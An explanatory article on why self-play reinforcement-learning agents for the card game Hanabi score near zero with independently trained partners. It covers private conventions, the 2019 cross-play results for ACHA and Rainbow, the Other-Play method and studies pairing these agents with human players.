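# Why self-play Hanabi agents fail with independently trained partners

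## Hanabi, self-play and the need for shared conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza created it, and it won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games, in 2013. It became a standard test for artificial intelligence after Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as one in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). *The Hanabi Challenge* also reported that learning agents that scored over 20 of 25 points with copies of themselves often scored close to zero with partners that had learned the game separately. Later researchers have tried to explain and fix this failure. The explanation starts with the rules, which strictly limit what players may tell each other.

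### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, yellow, green, white and blue. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards, turned outward so that only the partner can read them. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, each running from 1 to 5. They share eight information tokens and three lives.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one token. The player names a colour or rank in the partner's hand and points out every card that matches. Discarding removes a card from the game face up and recovers one token, but players may not discard while they have all eight. A player who plays a card tries to add it to a stack, and may do so without knowing what the card is. If it is the next card its colour needs, it stays on the stack, and a 5 that completes a stack recovers a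 token. Otherwise the card is removed from the game and the players lose a life. After discarding or playing a card, the player draws a new one.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

Under the published rules, a Hanabi team that loses all three lives scores zero, but some researchers give it a point for every card it had successfully played. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these strict and partial scoring, and in its data the choice changes which teams score higher. Under strict scoring, teams of one human and one program averaged 7.2 points, and teams of two programs averaged 10.7. Under partial scoring, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7. A third failed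 play ended 57% of the human–program games but only 26% of the games between two programs.

The choice of scoring rule especially affects reported scores for mismatched partners, since they are the ones who lose lives. A pair that builds eight cards and then loses its third life scores 8 under one rule and 0 under the other. A cross-play score (the score of a team made up of agents from separate training runs) therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

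### Why literal hints run out

The grounded information in a hint is what it literally states about the cards, regardless of who gave it or why. If a player points at the first and third cards and names red, the partner learns that those two are red and the other three are not.

Hints are scarce in Hanabi. Identifying a card requires knowing both its colour and its rank, so identifying the 25 cards of a perfect game would take 50 hints if each hint touched one card. A two-player team starts with eight hint tokens, and completed stacks return four usable ones (the fifth arrives when the game is over). The rest must come from discards. Of the 50 cards, the players want to play 25, and Bard and colleagues count another 10 as still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, too late to earn a usable token. That leaves 15 discards, for a maximum of 8 + 4 + 15 = 27 hints by their count. A hint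 can touch several cards at once, and players can rule out more possibilities by counting the cards they see, but Bard and colleagues still judge the supply too small.

A player needs to know only whether a card can be played, not its exact identity, but often can't determine even that. Fukushima and colleagues describe a case in which hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5, with the red stack at 1 and the blue stack at 3. After the player counts the visible cards, eight unseen copies match that description, and three of them (one red 2 and two blue 4s) can be played. A player who played the card knowing only the literal content of the hints would fail five times in eight.

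Experienced human pairs do far better than such arithmetic implies. In 425 games from hanab.live, Fukushima and colleagues calculated that 31.4% of the cards played should have failed on literal information alone, but only 5.3% did. Some of that difference can be explained without an elaborate code, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also lowers the failure rate. The site's community also publishes and teaches a system of play, so the figure describes practised players rather than casual ones.

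Still, good players rely on conventions to communicate much that is not in the literal hint. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) describe conventions in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. "Discard your oldest card first" is one. Bard and colleagues give another, in which players hint at a card only if it is playable, so any hint amounts to an instruction to play. Silence can carry meaning too. If partners always warn each other before a valuable card is thrown away, no warning means the discard is safe.

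Some conventions are easier for a new partner to work out than others. A newcomer who assumes that their partner is trying to help may well guess that a hint marks a useful card, but would not guess the code used by HatBot, a hand-written program for five players. HatBot chooses a recommended move for each teammate, represents each move as a number, and adds the numbers in modular arithmetic (counting that wraps round, as on a clock). Its choice of hint tells the teammates the sum. Each teammate can see the others' cards, works out their recommended moves, and subtracts those numbers from the sum to find their own move. Teams made up entirely of HatBots average 22.56 points, but the code is useless to a partner who does not know it.

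### One hint with two meanings

Suppose two teams use different codes in a game where the blue stack has reached 2 and the red stack is empty. Every hint in this example touches one card. In team A, a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "discard it". Team B reverses these meanings.

Two Hanabi teams, A and B, can each play well using different conventions. To get a blue 3 played, a player in team A hints "blue" and a player in team B hints "3". To get a spare blue 1 discarded, a player in team A hints "1" and a player in team B hints "blue". Neither convention is better than the other, but they conflict when a player from team A is paired with a player from team B. If the team A player hints "blue" to get a blue 3 played, the team B player will discard it.

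| Hint | Card touched | What the partner does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hints "blue" | blue 3 | B discards it | a playable card is gone |
| A hints "1" | blue 1 | B plays it | one life lost |
| B hints "blue" | blue 1 | A plays it | one life lost |
| B hints "3" | blue 3 | A discards it | a playable card is gone |

All four hints are true, and the receiver can't detect a misreading from their literal content, since a card known only to be blue could be the 3, and a card known only to be a 1 could be the red 1. Three misreadings that each lose a life end the game, and under strict scoring the pair gets zero points. A person would probably grow suspicious after losing the first life, but an agent that has only played with partners who share its code has had no reason to learn to doubt their hints.

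Trained agents do develop conflicting conventions. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as probably safe to discard, and another that used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

### How self-play produces a private code

These agents learned by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, in this case points. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, so that choices followed by more reward become more likely. This takes many games. One of the 2019 agents trained for about 20 billion turns, which *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post announcing the software, estimates to be roughly 300 million games. No human partner could play that many, but in self-play the same learning process controls every player in the team, so the agent always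 has a partner.

Self-play agents learn their conventions during training, and a convention can start by accident. Suppose that early in training the agent happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner's blue card is playable. Playing a card after such a hint then works slightly better than chance, so the agent learns to do so when it receives the hint. That makes the hint more useful, so the agent learns to give it more often when the blue card is playable, which strengthens the convention. A different accident could have led to "blue" meaning discard. The accidents depend on the seed, a number that fixes the randomness in a training run (one complete training of an agent from its own random starting point).

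An established convention is also hard to change. Bard and colleagues explain that a signal's meaning depends on all the situations in which players use it, so adopting a better convention requires the hinting player to change behaviour in many situations at once while the receiver changes too. Their extreme case is the babbling equilibrium, in which players neither try to communicate nor listen, and neither player gains by being the first to start.

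### Why the same method is safe in poker

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker that beat people they had never trained with. They can do this because these are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Let u(x, y) be what the first player wins when the first uses strategy x and the second uses y. Suppose that two separate training runs have found two different equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Then

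u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

The first step holds because y is the second player's best reply to x, so switching to y′ cannot lower u. The second holds because x′ is the first player's best reply to y′. The last two steps repeat the argument with the equilibria swapped. The chain ends at the value it began with, so all four values are equal, and the players can use strategies from different equilibria without changing either player's payoff. Against an opponent who plays something worse, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well. MacQueen and Wright (2023) state in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that this requires self-play to reach an equilibrium.

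In Hanabi both players want u to be high, so neither pushes it down, and the first and third steps of the chain fail. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a very small game in which two players each choose a or b, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing a and both choosing b are equilibria with the best possible payoff. A player who learned a in one training run and a player who learned b in another both get 0 when paired, although neither made a mistake in training. Teams A and B above are in the same position.

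This removes a guarantee, but self-play may still succeed. MacQueen and Wright point out that programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players, where the guarantee is also missing. Only experiments can show whether separate runs in Hanabi settle on incompatible codes, and how much this hurts their performance together.

### Self-play, cross-play, ad hoc team play and zero-shot coordination

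Self-play is a way of testing as well as training. An agent's self-play score is its average when its own policy fills every seat.

In cross-play, agents from separate training runs form one team. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe the usual calculation for two players in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. Each pair plays in both seating orders, because who moves first may matter, and the pair's score is the average of the two. The scores from several training runs form a square grid, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. Researchers then compare the average self-play score with the average cross-play score. A large gap suggests private conventions. A small gap is a good sign only if the scores are high, because agents that play badly with everyone also have a small gap. Most published studies run one program with different seeds, as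 an easier substitute for having separate parties write their own programs.

In ad hoc team play, an agent plays with unknown partners who may have any habits. Learning about them can be part of the task. Bard and colleagues recommended showing the agent ten games that its future partners had played among themselves, then letting it join them for a single game.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) treat zero-shot coordination as a problem for the designers of agents. They ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on beforehand if their agents must cooperate at their first meeting, with no sample games and no time to adapt. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, specify that the designers may share a general learning rule that isn't tied to any particular game, but no policies. The designers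 could therefore agree to train agents so that no strategy depends on which colour is which, but not that blue means "play".

Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork also assume different partners. In zero-shot coordination, the partner's designer also prepared it to play with strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be a self-play agent with its own conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) argues that doing well with any such agent is the wrong goal, because few good self-play policies in Hanabi are also suited to coordinating with strangers. That seems right as advice to someone designing both sides, but it is less useful for an agent that has to join an existing team.

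Hu and colleagues use cross-play as an easy first test of zero-shot coordination. They argue that if agents from two runs of the same method cannot cooperate, the method is unlikely to work with agents trained in some other way, let alone with people. However, a high cross-play score does not show that people will find the agent easy to play with.

Bard and colleagues described their test of mixed teams as ad hoc team play. However, their agents did not use sample games, and the scores depended only on whether the agents' conventions happened to match, so it was what researchers later called a cross-play test.

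## The 2019 experiment and what it showed

Bard and colleagues tested two learning agents, ACHA and Rainbow. Both averaged more than 20 points in two-player self-play, but their different learning methods affected how much their conventions varied from run to run.

### The two agents

ACHA, the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, has a learned actor, which chooses actions, and a learned critic, which estimates how many more points the team will score. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. ACHA also has a recurrent memory, so its choices can depend on the whole game so far. It trained for 20 billion turns.

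Rainbow is a value-based agent that other researchers had developed for Atari video games. It estimates how many points will follow from each legal action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It trained for 100 million turns, which took about a week on one graphics processor. Rainbow has no memory of anything except the last action. The game software records what the hints have established about each card and shows this to both agents, so the literal content of earlier hints remains available. But Rainbow can't take account of when a hint came or what happened before it.

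The best ACHA agent averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play and got a perfect score in 15.1% of its games. The best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64, with perfect scores in 2.5% of games. Both were competent with copies of themselves, though SmartBot, a hand-written program, scored higher than either, with an average of 22.99.

### Eleven agents in every pairing

The ACHA agent that scored 22.73 came from a population of agents trained in parallel. An automatic procedure adjusted their settings during training, including the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly an agent is rewarded for keeping its choice of action random. Because this procedure links the members of a population, they can't serve as independently trained partners. For cross-play, Bard and colleagues used 50 separate ACHA runs with fixed settings. About a third of these runs got stuck below 15 points. The test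 included the ten runs with the best final training scores and the single best Rainbow agent.

Every agent played with every other agent and with itself, for 1,000 games per pairing, with a random player starting each game. These are the average scores for six of the eleven agents (the numbers are ACHA agents):

| | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | Rainbow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.84 | 0.01 | 2.03 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
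| 3 | 0.01 | 21.67 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.08 | 21.72 | 3.43 | 0.04 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 3.43 | 21.24 | 0.02 | 2.03 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 20.70 | 0.00 |
| Rainbow | 1.32 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 2.03 | 0.00 | 20.52 |

Agents 4 and 5 were the best mixed pair, with 3.43 points. Agents 3 and 8 never averaged more than 0.18 with any other agent, although both scored over 20 in self-play. The mean over all 55 mixed pairs was 1.03 points.

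*A Cooperative Benchmark* gives a higher figure, "2 or 3 points" for mixed ACHA pairs. It probably comes from the row averages in the full table, which run from 1.91 to 3.31 but include each agent's score with itself. Without the self-play games, the 45 pairs of different ACHA agents average 1.0. The blog post also reports that a simple hand-coded strategy that gives hints at random averages 5.1, which is higher than either figure for the mixed pairs.

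The test used strict scoring, so an average near zero doesn't show whether a pair failed at once or played reasonably for a while before losing its third life. *A Cooperative Benchmark* says that the mixed teams "strike out almost immediately", but it gives no figures for game length.

The four-player version used only ACHA agents, the ten best from 30 runs. In each mixed team, one agent joined three copies of another. Bard and colleagues recommend building larger teams this way because, if the partners also differed from one another, a bad score might come from a clash among them and not from the agent under test. The agents averaged between 17.83 and 20.64 with copies of themselves, but the 90 mixed teams averaged about 1.6, even though three of the four players in each team shared a code. Agent 1 did best as a newcomer, scoring 7.28 with three copies of agent 7, but agent 7 scored only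 4.30 with three copies of agent 1.

None of these agents saw the ten recommended sample games. Rainbow could not have used them because it has no memory. ACHA's memory might in principle help it notice a misunderstanding partway through a game, but it had not practiced this in self-play. The experiment did not test how well an agent trained to adapt to its partners would do.

The test also left out hand-coded programs. None was written in the same programming language as the test software, so each would have needed its own translation, which could have introduced errors. Bard and colleagues tried pairing ACHA with SmartBot, but SmartBot crashed every time. SmartBot works out what its own cards might be by assuming that everyone else follows its rules. If a partner breaks those rules, SmartBot may conclude that a card has no possible identity. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the pair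 then scored zero. Bard and colleagues assumed "without further evidence" that other hand-coded programs would do equally badly.

### What the hints meant to each agent

The low scores alone don't prove that conventions caused them. Bard and colleagues provide better evidence in tables of how often each action followed another in an agent's self-play games. Two of these tables describe ACHA agents. Their most common replies to seven of the ten possible hints are shown below, with cards numbered from the oldest in the hand (first) to the newest (fifth).

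| Hint | One ACHA agent | Another ACHA agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red | discards fourth card (38%) | plays fifth card (97%) |
| yellow | discards fourth card (45%) | plays second card (94%) |
| green | discards fourth card (37%) | plays fourth card (99%) |
| white | discards fourth card (44%) | plays fourth card (98%) |
| blue | discards fourth card (44%) | plays second card (95%) |
| 1 | plays fifth card (64%) | plays third card (73%) |
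| 5 | plays fourth card (55%) | plays fifth card (97%) |

The agent in the middle column is likely to discard its fourth card after any colour hint. The agent in the right-hand column interprets a red hint as pointing to the fifth card, a yellow or blue hint to the second, and a green or white hint to the fourth. Having two colours for one position is probably useful, because players can only name colours that are in their partner's hand.

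When these two agents play together, the right-hand agent might hint "green" because its partner's fourth card is playable. The partner then discards that card 37% of the time, plays its first or second card another 33% of the time, and almost never plays the fourth. The middle agent might hint "white" because its partner's fourth card is useless. The partner then plays that card 98% of the time, and the team loses a life.

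These percentages are averages over many situations in self-play, so an agent's reply to a particular hint from an unfamiliar partner could differ. They also cover only two agents and can't account for every low score in the test. But they show that two runs of the same program can produce agents that score similarly in self-play yet give the same hints contradictory meanings.

### Rainbow agents understand each other

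The tables for three separate Rainbow agents are much more alike. When the partner names any rank from 1 to 4, all three most often play their newest card, between 37% and 54% of the time. They name colours only a quarter to a third as often as ACHA agents do, and Bard and colleagues found no sign that particular colours had special meanings.

The paper gives two speculative reasons why separate Rainbow runs might learn similar strategies. An agent that remembers only the last action has far fewer strategies available, so separate runs are more likely to find the same one. Rainbow also starts by choosing actions largely at random. Random players lose all their lives in almost every game, so the agent's estimates for all actions fall towards zero. Separate runs may therefore begin learning useful play from nearly the same estimates, whatever their seeds.

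The cross-play test included only one Rainbow agent because the Rainbow agents were so similar. Its low scores came from games with ACHA agents, and nobody tested Rainbow agents with each other until the following year. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five Rainbow agents separately, for 37.5 to 55 million turns each. They used the two-player game, scored lost games as zero and played 1,000 games per pair.

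The five Rainbow agents averaged 18.6 points in self-play and 18.8 with each other. Every mixed pair scored between 18.30 and 19.33, and one agent did better with each of the other four than with itself. Self-play training therefore doesn't always lead to private codes. *The Hanabi Challenge* concludes that such techniques "fail to collaborate at all" with unknown teammates, which is too broad for separate runs of one method because it fits ACHA but not Rainbow.

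### Rainbow with hand-written partners

Agents that play well with each other might still fail with other partners, so Canaan and colleagues paired the five Rainbow agents with seven hand-written programs that none of them had trained with. Each program works through an ordered list of rules, such as "play a card that is certain to be playable" or "give a hint about a playable card". The rules resemble how a casual human player might play and rely mostly on grounded information.

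The Rainbow agents averaged between 3.69 and 4.67 points with these partners. Two of the seven programs lower the average because they play badly with everyone: LegalRandom picks any legal move, and Flawed was deliberately built to be a bad partner. Without those two, the average is 5.9. The other five programs follow different rules but still average 14.8 when paired with one another, so they are not difficult partners in general. The Rainbow agents score almost 19 among themselves, yet with these five programs they averaged less than half of what the five average with one another.

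The results also varied with how cautious the partner was. Three of the five programs (IGGI, Internal and Outer) play a card only when they are certain it is playable. The other two, VDB and Piers, will play a card that has at least about a 60% chance of being playable. Rainbow agents averaged roughly 8 points with VDB and Piers, with a best score of 8.94, but only about 4 with IGGI and Internal. Canaan and colleagues suggest that partners that take risks are better suited to Rainbow's habit of hinting at playable cards. A rank hint from a Rainbow agent is usually a signal to play a card at once, but a cautious partner waits for a second hint. The researchers did not check the games to see which side misread the other more often, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

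This kind of failure can also happen with conventions less strange than the ACHA agents' position codes. Many people would guess the convention "I only hint at playable cards", but an agent that has learned to depend on it completely still does badly with a partner who does not act on it.

Canaan and colleagues also tried training Rainbow with the hand-written programs instead of with itself. One agent trained with all seven, with no input identifying its current partner. After training, it averaged 10.38 points with them and 5.62 with a copy of itself. The agent trained only with IGGI scored 11.01 with IGGI and 0.37 with its own copy.

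The researchers attribute that last result to the habits a trainee picks up from IGGI. IGGI prefers to hint at playable cards, so its trainee may learn to play any card it receives a hint about. IGGI never plays a card on partial information, so the trainee can give it misleading hints without consequence. The trainee therefore learns to trust every hint but not to give reliable ones. This works tolerably well with IGGI, but two such trainees paired together give each other careless hints and act on all of them.

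So agents trained without self-play can have the same weakness. What an agent learns depends on its training partners, and a fixed hand-written partner can leave larger gaps than a copy of the agent would. The choice of partner does seem to matter a good deal. A follow-up later that year, *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020), found that most Rainbow agents played well only with partners they had met in training, but that one training partner led to a much more general policy.

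### How other researchers took up the result

Hanabi also became part of a wider research programme called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper co-authored by Allan Dafoe, set out this programme and called for research on cooperation with and between AI systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI credits the paper with leading to a $15 million foundation for such work.

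The paper argues that machine learning research had focused too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, which give agents no chance to learn to cooperate. It names Hanabi as one of the common-interest games that researchers were beginning to study, and says that reasoning about others' beliefs is probably important in it. However, the paper cites a study of a different cooperative game, Overcooked, when it mentions that artificial agents can be sensitive to narrow sets of strategies. Hanabi seems to have been mainly an example of a worthwhile problem for the programme, and the low cross-play scores had a more direct influence elsewhere.

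The 2019 test influenced research on zero-shot coordination. Jakob Foerster, one of two lead authors on *The Hanabi Challenge*, worked with Hu, Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich on Other-Play, the first method aimed at closing the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. As in the 2019 test, they paired agents from separate runs. But they looked for a training method that would keep agents from adopting arbitrary conventions, rather than for an agent that could adapt to a stranger's conventions.

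## Other-Play: training against relabelled partners

Other-Play is based on the idea that private codes arise when agents must choose between options that the game does not distinguish. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game much simpler than Hanabi.

### The lever game

Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Both players know what each lever is worth, but they have no shared names or order for the levers, so neither can rely on a rule such as "take the leftmost".

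Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 in every game. A separate training run also settles on a 1-point lever, but picks the same one only one time in nine, so players from separate runs average about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that a player can single out from the payoffs, and two players who both choose it for that reason get 0.9 every time.

Ordinary self-play agents never learn to choose the 0.9-point lever, because a team that can practise together always does better with a 1-point lever. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 seeds, the self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed when paired with agents from other seeds. The Other-Play agents scored 0.9 in both cases.

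The 0.9 lever is the better choice only if the partner has also prepared to play with a stranger. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent preparing for ordinary self-play partners should pick among the 1-point levers. Those partners never choose the 0.9 lever, so choosing it would earn nothing.

### Symmetries and the two objectives

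A symmetry, written φ, is a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. For every state s, action a and next state s′, it must satisfy

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the probability of reaching the next state. The same must hold for the rewards and for what each player observes. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the payoff would change. As *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) puts it, the 0.9 lever is the choice that every symmetry leaves alone.

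In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 permutations of the five colours. Ranks can't be permuted in this way because every stack runs from 1 to 5 and each colour has three 1s but only one 5.

Applying a symmetry φ to a policy π gives φ(π), the same strategy under different labels. If π uses a blue hint to mean "play your newest card" and φ swaps blue with red, then φ(π) uses a red hint to mean the same thing.

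Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair that maximises

J(π₁, π₂).

Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

the average over all symmetries φ, each with equal probability. If both players in the lever game settle on the same 1-point lever, they score 1 on the self-play objective. On the Other-Play objective they score only 1/9, because φ moves the partner's choice to each of the nine levers equally often. The 0.9 lever scores 0.9 on both.

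The formula relabels only one player, but it gives the same average score as relabelling both players at random and independently. Applying the same symmetry ψ to both policies doesn't change the score, so J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)). If ψ is chosen at random, then ψφ is also a random symmetry and is independent of ψ, so the two policies are relabelled independently.

Two designers who run the same method without shared labels cannot control which relabelled version of a strategy comes out of training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the designers can do no better than to agree on Other-Play, and that neither would gain by switching to another learning rule while the other kept Other-Play. Their argument assumes that all the best policies are compatible with each other, which is not true of every game.

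### Training with shuffled colours

Other-Play makes a small change to training. At the start of each game, each agent receives its own random permutation of the colours, which relabels the colours in both its observations and its actions.

Suppose one agent sees blue cards as green and its partner sees them as white. When the first agent hints "green", the software translates the hint to blue, the real colour, and the partner receives it as "white". Both agents still see the same ranks and card positions. The partner also sees the blue stack as white, so it can still match the hinted cards to the right stack. But a code in which green means "play your fourth card" can't develop, because across training games the first agent's "green" reaches its partner as each of the five colours equally often.

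Other-Play only blocks codes that depend on which colour a player names. A team can still learn that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule. Hu and colleagues found an agent that did this. Hayler and colleagues describe Other-Play as making a policy equivariant, meaning that relabelling the game relabels the policy's choices in the same way. An equivariant policy can still contain a private code like the fifth-card rule.

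Agents can also still use codes based on rank. Bard and colleagues tabulated the conventions of two ACHA agents, which disagreed on the meaning of the hint "1" as well as of colour hints. Shuffling colours would not have removed the disagreement over "1".

### Cross-play scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the strongest self-play method of the time, which Hu and Foerster (2019) introduced in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A learning agent has to try random actions to discover better ones, but its partner can't tell a random hint from a meaningful one. SAD therefore also shows the partner, during training, which action the agent currently rates best, even when the agent does something else. After training, the agent always takes its best-rated action, so the partner no longer needs the extra information. The best of 13 SAD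 runs averaged 24.01 points in two-player self-play. SAD makes it easier for partners to learn from each other's actions, but it doesn't stop them from learning arbitrary meanings for those actions.

Some of the agents also trained on an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

The test compared four methods. Each method was used to train 12 models, three with different seeds for each of four network designs. The designs had one or two ordinary layers before the memory layers, with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. Every pair of models trained by the same method played 10,000 games.

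| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score by almost 13 points and lowered its self-play score by only 0.04. Players in the lever game give up a tenth of a point to coordinate reliably with strangers, but the loss in Hanabi was so small that codes tied to particular colours can't have been essential to scoring 24.

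The auxiliary task alone did even better than Other-Play alone, so much of the final score of 22.07 comes from something other than symmetries. Hu and Foerster had introduced the task to improve self-play. Hu and colleagues think it helps here because it encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions.

Other-Play's results also depended on network design. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across seeds, while those with larger networks developed different strategies and scored lower when paired. Bard and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why Rainbow agents resembled one another.

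Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) helped to separate the effect of the seed from that of the network in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*. They paired 13 of the published SAD agents, which differed only in seed and averaged 23.97 in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play. The cross-play score is higher than the 2.52 for SAD agents with mixed network designs, but it shows that changing only the seed still removes most of the score. They also trained 12 new Other-Play agents, again differing only in seed, which averaged 23.1 in self-play and 16.88 in cross-play. Other-Play's large improvement in cross-play therefore held up in a second set of training runs, but a gap of more than six points between self-play and cross-play remained.

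Hu and colleagues had tried other approaches before Other-Play. In one, each new agent learned to play with the previous one, starting from a random player. Over ten levels, the cross-play score never exceeded 6.87. In another, they trained two separate populations of four agents. Members of different populations averaged about 20 points together, mainly because they seldom gave colour hints, which the two populations used in different ways. Hu and colleagues found these agents hard for people to play with.

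### Games with people

To test whether Other-Play also helps with human partners, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. The Other-Play agent had also trained on the auxiliary task. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

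People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. In 20 comparisons on the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, tied two and lost three. These averages use partial scoring, which keeps points earned before the lives ran out. Under strict scoring, which gives zero when all lives are lost, 11 of the 20 games with the Other-Play agent would have scored above zero, compared with three of the 20 with the self-play agent.

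Unlike self-play agents that fail with almost everyone, this one averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, compared with 23.99 with itself. It had probably trained on the auxiliary task, since *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* lists its result with people under that method. Hu and colleagues had also picked it for its good cross-play score, so it may be better than a typical run. Even so, it lost far more points with people than the 3 it lost with agents from other seeds. Its good score across seeds was therefore a poor guide to its games with people, and how badly a self-play agent fails depends heavily on how its partner differs from it.

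The trial was small, and each person played each agent only once. Siu and colleagues also criticise it for using only two decks, though that is hard to reconcile with the 20 comparisons by deck that Hu and colleagues report. The result is good evidence that this Other-Play agent suited casual players better than this self-play agent did, but not that it was a good partner by other standards. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier hand-coded program, designed for human partners, that averaged around 15 points with people.

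Siu and colleagues made this kind of direct comparison in 2021. Their 29 participants each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program that crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA. Participants did not know which agent was which, and a main aim of the study was to find out what they thought of each.

The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This is no evidence that training for unknown partners produced a better teammate than a set of rules, though it doesn't prove the agents were equally good. Scores were higher in the last three games than in the first three, which suggests that people were adapting to the agents or to the game. The study did not include a self-play agent, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 trial.

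The participants' opinions were much less even. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and felt that they and it understood each other better. They clearly favoured SmartBot in every direct comparison except mental workload. Some reported a low workload with the Other-Play agent because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

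The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced were especially critical of the Other-Play agent, while experienced players and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings. The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

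Siu and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that Other-Play assumes the partner has also trained to play with strangers. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss mistakes afterwards. An experienced player has expectations that the agent has never had a reason to learn.

### When several policies are equally good

Treutlein and colleagues found a problem that occurs even when both sides use Other-Play. Their example is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose.

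Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random. If they match, they can do better than chance in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Relabelling doesn't interfere with either plan, because it renames the levers for the whole game, and "the lever we just chose" means the same thing under any names. If the players don't match, they choose at random again.

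A team that repeats and a team that switches both average 0.5 points. Each averages zero in the first round, then is certain to score a point in the second in the half of games where the players matched. Treutlein and colleagues prove that both policies maximise a version of the Other-Play objective that also treats the players as interchangeable. But if a player who repeats meets one who switches, they always clash after a successful first round, and their average falls to −0.5. In practice, some Other-Play runs produced the repeating policy and others the switching policy.

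The fix is to add a rule for choosing among the best policies. Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with fixed random weights to assign every possible course of a game a number that doesn't depend on labels. Each designer trains several candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest average number. They proved that this method is optimal when designers can share a learning algorithm but no labels. In two small lever games, the method brought cross-play scores close to the maximum.

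However, the designers must agree on the same random network beforehand. That is as arbitrary as agreeing that blue means "play", which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. Some ties can be broken more naturally; for instance, a preference for simple strategies would favour repeating over switching. But in Treutlein and colleagues' other example, the best policies under Other-Play all designate one player to change levers after a failed first round, and the choice of player seems arbitrary. They would rather have both players choose at random again, even though this scores lower on the objective.

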